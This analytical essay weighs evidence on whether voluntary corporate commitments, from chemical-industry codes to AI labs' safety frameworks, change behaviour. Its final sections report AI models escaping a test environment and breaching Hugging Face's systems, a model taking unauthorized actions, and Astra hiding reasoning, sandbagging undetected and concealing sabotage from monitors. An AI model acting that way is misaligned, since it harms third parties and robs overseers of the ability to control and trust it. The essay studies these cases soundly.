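All of these numbers are judgements, and the starting odds matter a lot. A reader who thinks unenforced promises rarely change anything might start at 1 to 9, and the same memo would move that reader to 5 to 9, or about 36 percent. If the investigator publishes her starting odds and the ratio she gave each piece of evidence, the reader can redo the calculation and see whether the two of them disagree about the memo or only about AI companies in general.

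## What studies of corporate codes and industry self-regulation found

Older industries are a better basis for those starting odds than opinions about AI companies, because their firms have made voluntary promises for decades. Much of the best evidence comes from American chemical plants. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required manufacturers to report the toxic chemicals each plant releases, and it publishes the reports in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. Because reporting is mandatory, researchers can compare companies that made a promise with those that did not, without depending on what either group chose to disclose.

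### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The main American trade association responded at the end of the 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

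The codes specified activities but let each company set its own targets. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy the demand for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

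King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, the opposite of the selection pattern for Article VIII, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The study therefore provides no evidence that membership reduced pollution and only weak evidence that it increased pollution.

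The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over those years, which the association could have cited as impressive progress. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, and the speed-up came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined, in which case comparing the two groups understates what it achieved. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

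Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection by using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but have no direct effect on the plant under study. For example, if local politics force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure should not change what its Louisiana plant releases. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

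This method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to Louisiana. The size of the estimate also seems to depend on the data and the measure. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. Like the later version, it did not find that the programme had reduced pollution on average. It found an increase of 7 to 9 percent, but only in some of its analyses.

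The same two economists found the reverse for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 percent. When they matched similar plants instead of using instrumental variables, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 percent on the same base, which they still valued at $180 million a year in avoided losses. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both methods show a benefit.

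Companies had stronger reasons of their own to prevent accidents than to reduce emissions. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and attracts public attention. It can also harm rival companies. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this spillover grew after a major crisis in the chemical industry and shrank once the industry set up its self-regulatory institution. This partly protected the industry's shared reputation, whether or not members polluted less.

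### What certification added

In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. Outside certification seems like the obvious remedy for a programme in which companies assessed themselves.

Two studies found that adding third-party certification to voluntary industry programs had no statistically significant effect on pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members and non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used the same approach to study accidents at 1,136 plants.

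The most likely reason is that auditors certified companies' management systems, not their emissions. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, companies had to show that they had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the standard didn't require any particular level of emissions, so a heavily polluting plant could pass. By then, the programme also added much less to members' legal obligations, because the law required 75 percent of its original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988.

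These results do not rule out a small benefit. Every member faced the new rule at once, so other events that affected only members could have hidden such a benefit. The draft also describes two careful studies of ISO 14001, a similar international standard. Both found that certified plants cut pollution more than others did, but plants chose whether to seek certification, so selection may again explain the difference.

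King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. One detailed history credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute oversaw fewer companies than Responsible Care did, those companies competed less, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. This is a single success with no comparison group, but it suggests that inspectors matter more when someone can act on what they find.

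In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King later listed what effective programmes have in common: outside pressure from campaigners or a regulatory threat; impartial evaluation of compliance, often by third parties; and forums for revising the rules. The certification results suggest that impartial evaluation is not enough on its own.

### The 33/50 programme

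In 1991 the EPA started a different kind of voluntary programme, which asked chief executives to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. They did not have to set a numerical target and faced no penalty for dropping out. In return they received certificates and good publicity. The EPA reported that the country had reached the 50 percent goal in 1994.

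Early research attributed part of this fall to the programme. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 and found that participation significantly reduced releases, after adjusting for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. Participation also lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. The short-run cost suggests that participants did something they would not otherwise have done.

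Later work weakened that conclusion. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, note that the effect disappeared in a 2007 reassessment that accounted for changes over time. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, explain that companies could count reductions they had made before the programme existed. A hypothetical company that released 100 tonnes in 1988, 65 in 1991 and 50 in 1995 would have met the 50 percent goal, but it would have made 35 of the 50 tonnes of cuts before it was invited to join.

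Later studies of individual plants still disagreed. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 participating companies. Plants cut releases whether or not they had made their own commitment to the EPA, and making one was not associated with a larger cut. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating plants reduced releases significantly faster than non-participants, an effect that looked weaker in company-level data.

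The choice of comparison group may explain much of the conflict. Vidovic and Khanna compared plants within companies that had all joined, to find out what a commitment does when the plant itself gains nothing from it. If a chief executive's promise led the company to clean up all its plants, their method would miss that effect. Bi and Khanna's method could capture it, but is more open to distortion by differences between companies. The programme probably caused some reductions, though far fewer than the headline figure implies.

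Government attention seems to have helped. Griffiths and colleagues review studies finding that companies the government had already inspected were more likely to join 33/50 and more likely to cut emissions. They also studied a programme that Ohio started in 2007 by inviting 100 of its largest polluters to set reduction goals. Only 44 joined, but being invited was associated with a significant fall in a plant's air emissions whether or not it joined. Perhaps managers took the invitation as a warning. However, Ohio had chosen plants with unusually high emissions, and emissions at some of them would probably have fallen anyway.

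### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked which promises to self-police led to better compliance. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had promised to self-police without being explicitly threatened with sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through.

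A company that volunteers under threat may do only enough to make the threat go away. But regulators do not threaten companies at random, and they may have singled out facilities whose managers were already reluctant in ways the records did not show. The finding also does not mean that penalties are useless, since inspectors have influence partly because they can start a case that can end in a penalty. Short says in Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, a news account of the research, that activists can be another source of surveillance.

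Toffel and Short's related study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators scrutinised facilities less after the facilities committed to police themselves, even though such commitments depend on surveillance to work. Abnormal events that released toxic pollution became less common at facilities with clean records, but the study found no evidence of a decline at facilities with poor records. Relaxing inspections for every company that makes a pledge would therefore reward some of the companies least likely to keep it.

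Conditions inside a company matter too. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examined why some companies never carried out their share buyback plans. Firms in the sample adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Investors wanted evidence that managers would return spare cash to shareholders, and share prices usually rose when a company announced a plan. But in an average year, companies bought only about 9 percent of the shares available under their plans.

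Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board. Measures of this power included how many directors had arrived after the chief executive and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. Companies also bought back less when their directors sat on the boards of other firms that had left buyback plans unfulfilled, which suggests that executives learned from one another that they could do this without being penalised.

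Buyback plans specify a number of shares but no dates, and a company may have good reasons to wait, so low purchases do not prove that it never meant to buy. The study also cannot fully separate the effect of a powerful chief executive from the effects of other traits of companies that have one. Its main strength is that it can compare the promise and the conduct as numbers. Westphal and Zajac's *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), an earlier study of executive pay plans at more than 400 companies, found that symbolic measures could win positive reactions from shareholders and deter more substantive reforms. An expressive commitment can therefore do harm by making a stronger one seem unnecessary.

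### Nike's audits

A company that imposes a code on its suppliers can stop buying from them, which a trade association cannot do. Nike started inspecting its suppliers after campaigners exposed poor conditions in the factories that made its shoes and clothes. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause analysed Nike's audits of more than 800 factories in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Conditions stayed the same or got worse in almost 80 percent of the factories.

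The audits came from Nike and included no uninspected factories for comparison, so conditions might have been even worse without inspections. Stricter inspectors could also have made stable conditions look like decline. Still, years of inspections had not brought most factories up to the standard in Nike's code. Locke and his colleagues argued that monitoring worked better when Nike also helped factories schedule work and improve quality. Buyers contributed to violations too, since a late change to a large order may force a factory to choose between breaking the overtime limit and missing the delivery date.

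*Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2017) compared changes in about 300 Nike suppliers as some adopted lean manufacturing, which relies on trained workers to find and fix production problems. Adoption reduced serious violations of labour standards, mostly on pay and working hours, by 15 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on health and safety. Nike did not assign factories to its lean programme at random, so those that joined may have been more ready to improve.

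### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

The collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh in April 2013 killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers, and led to two rival safety programmes. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety was a contract between global unions and about 200 clothing brands, mostly European. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety was an agreement among a smaller group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap. Both paid for inspections, published the results and required members to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs.

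The main difference was that unions could enforce the Accord but not the Alliance. Under the Accord, they could take a brand to binding arbitration and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award. In 2016 unions brought Accord cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, alleging that the brands had failed to make suppliers repair their factories on time or to help them pay for the repairs. Both brands settled, and one agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

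By the end of 2018 each programme reported that factories had finished roughly nine tenths of the repairs its inspectors had ordered, so the completion figures do not show that arbitration made the difference. But the Accord covered more than 1,600 factories, over twice as many as the Alliance, and some factories belonged to both. Each programme also counted its own repairs and dropped factories that fell too far behind, which raises the average for those that remain. And the Alliance's members knew that critics would compare them with the Accord, which was stricter. The settlements show that the Accord's promise was enforceable, but the Alliance's record suggests that buyers under intense public scrutiny can get many repairs done without a contract like the Accord's.

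Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) provides stronger evidence about buyers because it reports a randomised trial. Bangladeshi law already required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many committees did little in practice. Working with 29 multinational buyers from the Alliance, Boudreau randomly assigned some of 84 supplier factories to a programme in which the buyers enforced the requirement. Those factories complied better with the law, and their committees became more active. Measures of safety also improved slightly, with no detectable negative effect on wages or employment.

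Random assignment removes the selection problem in the chemical studies, but the trial was small, and factories with better management practices gained more. It tested strict enforcement of one legal rule by buyers who were already monitoring these factories, so a buyer with less influence might achieve less.

### Showing developers a code of ethics

Written principles might also influence employees directly. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), using the code of the largest association of computing professionals. They gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers eleven short stories that each ended in an ethical choice, such as whether to report a flaw. Some participants saw the code first, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of participants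 who had not seen it.

Vignettes record what people think they would do when nothing is at stake. A developer who answers correctly in a survey may stay silent when a manager wants to ship the product. But a code might help her at that moment by giving her something to cite, and the experiment could not detect that effect. Reading a code once is also different from working for years at a company that promotes and dismisses people according to it. The result is still good evidence that posting principles on a website is unlikely to have much effect.

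An experiment with real money gives a more hopeful result for promises people make themselves. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) had more than 21,000 people play an online game in which they could earn more by under-reporting their income for tax. Most participants first took one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Players took the oath just before the temptation and decided alone, whereas a company's pledge may be years old by the time a committee has to decide whether to keep it.

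### Which features went with real change

| Feature | Evidence that it helps | Evidence against, or main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | In Bangladesh, factories made most of the repairs that inspectors ordered. | Certification had no detectable effect in the studies by Vidovic and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Most of Nike's audited suppliers did not improve. |
| Sanctions | Arbitration under the Accord produced a $2.3 million settlement. | The Alliance reported a similar repair rate without arbitration by unions. Short and Toffel found less follow-through after explicit threats. |
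| Regulatory threat or attention | Closely watched facilities kept their promises more often, and inspected companies cut more under 33/50. | Regulators did not choose whom to inspect at random. Pressure also changes companies that make no promise. |
| Buyer leverage | Boudreau's randomised trial found better compliance. | The safety gains were small. Buyers' own orders can cause violations. |

The evidence for buyer leverage comes from the strongest research method, while the evidence for regulatory attention covers the widest range of settings. Audits worked best when the results went to someone who had power over the company and could act on them. The effect of sanctions is the hardest to judge, because the chemical association never used its power to expel members and the Accord's unions used their enforcement power only twice.

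Like the nuclear operators, the leading AI developers are few enough that inspectors could know each of them well. But they compete far harder than the operators did, so rivals gain more when one company slows down to keep a promise. They also have a shared reputation to protect, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. If they respond as those companies did, they may work hardest to prevent conspicuous accidents and less hard on harms that outsiders cannot easily trace to one company.

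Buyer leverage will be harder to reproduce in AI. A garment factory may depend on a handful of brands, but a leading AI developer has millions of customers, few of whom could hurt it by leaving. Governments and large businesses are the most likely exceptions, particularly if they make purchases conditional on outside tests. They would need technical help, because a dangerous capability that appears only under skilled questioning is harder to recognise than a cracked pillar in a factory.

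The largest difference between AI and the chemical industry is in measurement. Chemical plants reported their releases in pounds each year, whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, which let researchers find that members were doing no better than other companies. AI has no equivalent record covering both signatories and non-signatories over many years. Even with one, researchers would struggle to find a measure that meant the same thing from year to year, because a model can change more in six months than a chemical plant does in a decade.

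## What AI companies did when a commitment became expensive

AI companies have no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, so evidence of whether their commitments change behaviour has to come more from individual decisions. The most informative decisions are those a company makes when keeping a promise would mean giving up something it wants.

Suppose ten companies promise to let outsiders test every model before release. Five are willing to spend a lot to keep the promise, and five signed for the publicity. While testing is cheap, all ten do it, so a company picked at random has a 50 percent chance of being committed. Then a rival's launch makes each week of delay expensive. If four of the committed companies still wait for the testers, and one of the others does too, then four of the five that waited, or 80 percent, are committed.

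A costly test also shows roughly how much money a company will give up to keep a promise. If it gives up $10 million, then avoiding fines, protecting its reputation and acting on its convictions are together worth at least that much to it, though it might still break the promise for $500 million.

Outsiders hear about many of these cases from the companies. A company that quietly skips a promised safeguard has no reason to announce it, so the known cases may make the industry look better than it is.

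### How to code a revision

A company that sees an expensive test coming can avoid failing it by changing the promise first. Revisions therefore need the same scrutiny as breaches. For each clause that changed, the reader compares the old text with the new one and records five things:

1. **Direction.** The new clause may be stricter, looser or a mixture. One document can tighten some clauses and loosen others.
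2. **Timing.** The trigger is the event that would make the old clause expensive, such as a model reaching a threshold. The reader notes how long before or after it the change came.
3. **Notice.** The company may publish the change before it takes effect, on the same day, later or never.
4. **Stated reason.** A useful check is whether the reason would have justified the same change if no trigger had been near.
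5. **Substitute.** The company may have adopted something else that does the old clause's job.

If a company drops a 30-day testing rule a week before a launch, cites efficiency and puts nothing in its place, the revision is hardly better than a breach. A company has probably learned something if it replaces the rule a year before any launch with a list of tests that must be finished however long they take. Most cases fall in between, and the best ways to tell them apart are usually when the company made the change and what it put in the rule's place.

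### Promises that gave way

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem it called superalignment. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Chips were scarce, so using them for this work left fewer for products and new models.

OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received close to 20 percent and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

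A breach is hard to prove because the promise set no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could in principle have supplied most of the computing power in 2027. But the company spread the work across other groups without repeating the figure, and it never announced it was withdrawing the promise. By far the most likely reading is that OpenAI did not supply what it promised.

Google's pledge on weapons lasted longer. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It let the drone contract lapse. That October it also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. The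 pledge therefore seems to have influenced at least one expensive decision.

In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it had promised not to build. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that they thought democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law and human rights. Five months later it was one of four companies that won Pentagon AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google dropped the list just as military demand for AI was growing, but this doesn't prove that it went on to build anything the list had forbidden.

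OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework is harder to classify. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing one at "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar. This comparison overstates the change a little, because the old levels measured the risk left after safeguards, while the new thresholds measure capability before them. The revision also made some things stricter. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes its treatment of misaligned models inside the company as much better than the old version's single sentence on alignment, though still inadequate. Fifteen months after the revision, OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems during internal tests.

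### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise to pause AI development. As GovAI describes it, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

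Anthropic said the revision drew on more than two years' experience and was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to Semafor, an executive gave TIME a blunter explanation, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

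This argument has some force, and it also supports OpenAI's competitor clause, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in September 2023. A commitment to pause is useful mainly when rivals are ahead or close behind, because a company gives up little by pausing otherwise. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new approach avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the sirens, and a commitment to pause is meant to bind a company in the same way.

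The review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. It also raises the question of why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic cannot. Saying that Anthropic breached the text of its policy is too strong, because it had always kept the power to revise the policy and no model had publicly triggered the pause. The criticism is fairer if it concerns the employees and officials who relied on the promise to hold under competition and learned that it would not.

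| Change | Direction | Timing | Notice | Stated reason | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 percent promise, 2024 | Abandoned | Ten months into four years | None | None for the computing power | Work in other teams, with no figure |
| Google's principles, February 2025 | Looser | Five months before a Pentagon contract | Same day | Global competition and democratic leadership | Oversight and due diligence |
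| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Mixed | Two months before OpenAI said its models were nearing High in biology | Same day | Experience and faster releases | Clearer thresholds and more attention to misalignment |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure | Before any publicly known trigger | Same day | Experience and competition | Risk reports, a roadmap and outside review |

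None of the companies gave the public a chance to respond before the change took effect. Google and Anthropic also dropped a rule about what they would do and replaced it with rules about how they would decide or what they would disclose. Better disclosure makes a breach easier to detect, but Anthropic's new policy forbids less, so fewer actions count as breaches.

### Promises kept at a cost

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it added the safeguards that its policy reserved for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out this capability, as it had for earlier models, though it had not confirmed that Opus 4 had it. The company added filters that blocked dangerous questions about weapons and strengthened the security around the model's weights.

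These measures used computing power and engineers' time, and the filters sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The safeguards closely matched the policy in content and timing, which suggests that the policy shaped them. Fear of a scandal might have led to some filter anyway, but probably not to this particular set of safeguards.

The security half of the package is less impressive. Anthropic's changelog dates version 2.2 of the policy to 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. That version no longer required security to stop theft by employees with access to systems that handle the weights. A company can reasonably decide that it wrote an unrealistic rule, but because Anthropic changed this one so soon before it applied, it is impossible to know whether the company would have delayed the model to meet the original version.

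Anthropic faced a much more expensive test in February 2026. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days after it dropped the pause commitment. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued and told the court that the blacklisting could cost it billions of dollars in revenue.

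A federal judge temporarily blocked the measures in March, but courts were still ruling on the dispute in August. On 3 September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). So Anthropic faced consequences for its refusal for at least six months.

Publicity partly explains the refusal, which won Anthropic many new users and pleased its staff. But a company looking only for publicity could have gotten it by giving up less, and Anthropic could not have known in advance how customers would react. Anthropic kept its promise, and the written restrictions probably helped, because they replaced a general reluctance with two specific uses that it had to allow or refuse.

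The difference between Anthropic's two decisions that week fits the cost-of-breach condition. If Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon, everyone would have known within hours, and its reputation would have suffered immediately. Anthropic also removed its pause commitment publicly, but the commitment had not yet applied, so nobody could point to a particular dangerous model that Anthropic would otherwise have stopped building.

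### What happened with Astra

OpenAI's decisions about Astra are the best-documented test of a safety framework so far. The order of events matters because two separate incidents happened within about three weeks of each other. One set of models broke into outside systems, and another model came close to the framework's highest threshold.

- **21 July 2026.** OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. It named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased one, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Astra played no part.
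- **After the breach.** OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then allowed some jobs to resume under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- **7 August.** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused work on the model that did not meet new security requirements.
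- **18 August.** OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.
- **28 August.** It restarted that run.
- **1 September.** It confirmed that Astra was Critical.
- **3 September.** It released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get access within days, while the most powerful cyber functions stayed with a small group of trusted testers. The release came only 27 days after the first warning.

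OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the breach alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the inference it covers (running a model rather than adjusting it). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* overstates this as "a fifth of the machine", because the 20 percent applies only to monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's computing.

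OpenAI also gave Anthropic a chance to win customers when it warned Astra's users that safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was meanwhile advertising new models with 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. Even so, OpenAI's total sacrifice was moderate. It continued work on customer products, and on 7 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI needed "a little longer" but "hopefully not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

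### Why OpenAI slowed down

If OpenAI slowed down because of its Preparedness Framework, its actions should follow the Critical finding and apply mainly to Astra, as several do. On 7 August OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. For other models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it required monitoring only in reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. The framework can explain this difference because it requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. The Hugging Face breach cannot easily explain it, because the breach involved Sol but not Astra.

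OpenAI also acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. This counts in its favour, because a company trying to avoid its commitment could have kept testing until after the launch. And OpenAI does not appear to have used the framework's exception for cases where a competitor has already released an equally dangerous system with weaker safeguards.

The two-week training pause fits the framework less well. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its infrastructure, and the pause covered more than Astra. OpenAI has not published the dates, but if the pause began soon after the disclosure on 21 July, it was over or nearly over when the company reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August.

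According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This cannot be true of the first restrictions, which OpenAI itself says came immediately after the breach, though it may be true of the whole package, which also dealt with Astra.

Anthropic no longer had a commitment to pause, but it responded to similar incidents much as OpenAI did. After three incidents that it disclosed in late July, it stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Anthropic's response suggests that OpenAI would have paused some training even without its framework.

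One comparison cannot settle the matter, because the two companies watch each other and OpenAI's incident was worse. It was the only recently reported one in which a model escaped a closed test onto the internet. Anthropic's statements also show how little outsiders can see. On 14 August it argued that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it disclosed that it had suspended some training on unreleased models after the July incidents. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic suspended particular kinds of training rather than whole models, but few readers in August would have guessed that it had suspended any.

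The cynical explanation is that the companies paused for publicity. Both were preparing to sell shares, and halting a model because it is so powerful also advertises it. OpenAI told Axios about its delay before announcing it more widely (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also described the pause as "pacing", echoing *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some in the industry credited the letter for both companies' pauses.

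But the desire for good publicity explains the announcements better than it explains the decisions. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause only on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. A company seeking praise would have announced the pause at the start. The good publicity also came with the embarrassing admission that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

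Pressure from staff is a more plausible explanation. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have gone without a pause. Under the cost-of-breach condition, those departures are part of R. If OpenAI kept its promise because researchers would otherwise have resigned, the framework still had an effect, since it gave them a public standard to hold the company to.

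Legal exposure could also have encouraged caution, though probably not through the new AI statutes alone. OpenAI's official framework for California and the EU defines its highest cyber tier in nearly the same words as Critical. The framework prohibits deploying models whose risks are too high, but it doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to halt their development. A lawyer considering only that framework would have delayed the release and let training continue. Ordinary law gave OpenAI a better reason to restrict training, since victims of another break-in could bring claims. The main lawsuit over the breach came only on 29 September. But the EU's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, five days before the announcement, so the timing alone cannot rule out a legal motive.

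Members of Congress added to the pressure by calling for new safeguards after the incidents. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu discussed OpenAI's restrictions alongside a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Visible restraint might have weakened the case for such a law. This would explain why OpenAI wanted to be seen slowing down, but not why the strictest rules applied to Astra.

The breach probably led to the first restrictions and the two-week pause. The framework probably determined when the additional controls on Astra began and how strict they were, and contributed to the delayed release. The hold on the largest run probably had both causes, because OpenAI cited better containment as well as the need for more evidence that its models were aligned. Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. The case for the framework's effect would be much weaker if an internal memo from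 early August turned up that proposed the same delay without mentioning the framework.

mtslive, in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, calls the pause a strong data point against the prediction that AI companies would never slow down without being forced to. It does refute the word "never". But OpenAI slowed down after a serious breach, with staff leaving and lawmakers angry, and it restarted its largest run ten days after telling the public that it was on hold. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

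### Did Astra meet the standard for release?

OpenAI's framework allowed it to release a Critical model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the release did not break the promise if OpenAI's judgement that they did was sound. Some of the evidence supported that judgement. In simulated tests designed to prompt models to attack nearby security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 percent of cases when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many warnings as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

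Other results were worse. Astra had more control over its visible reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

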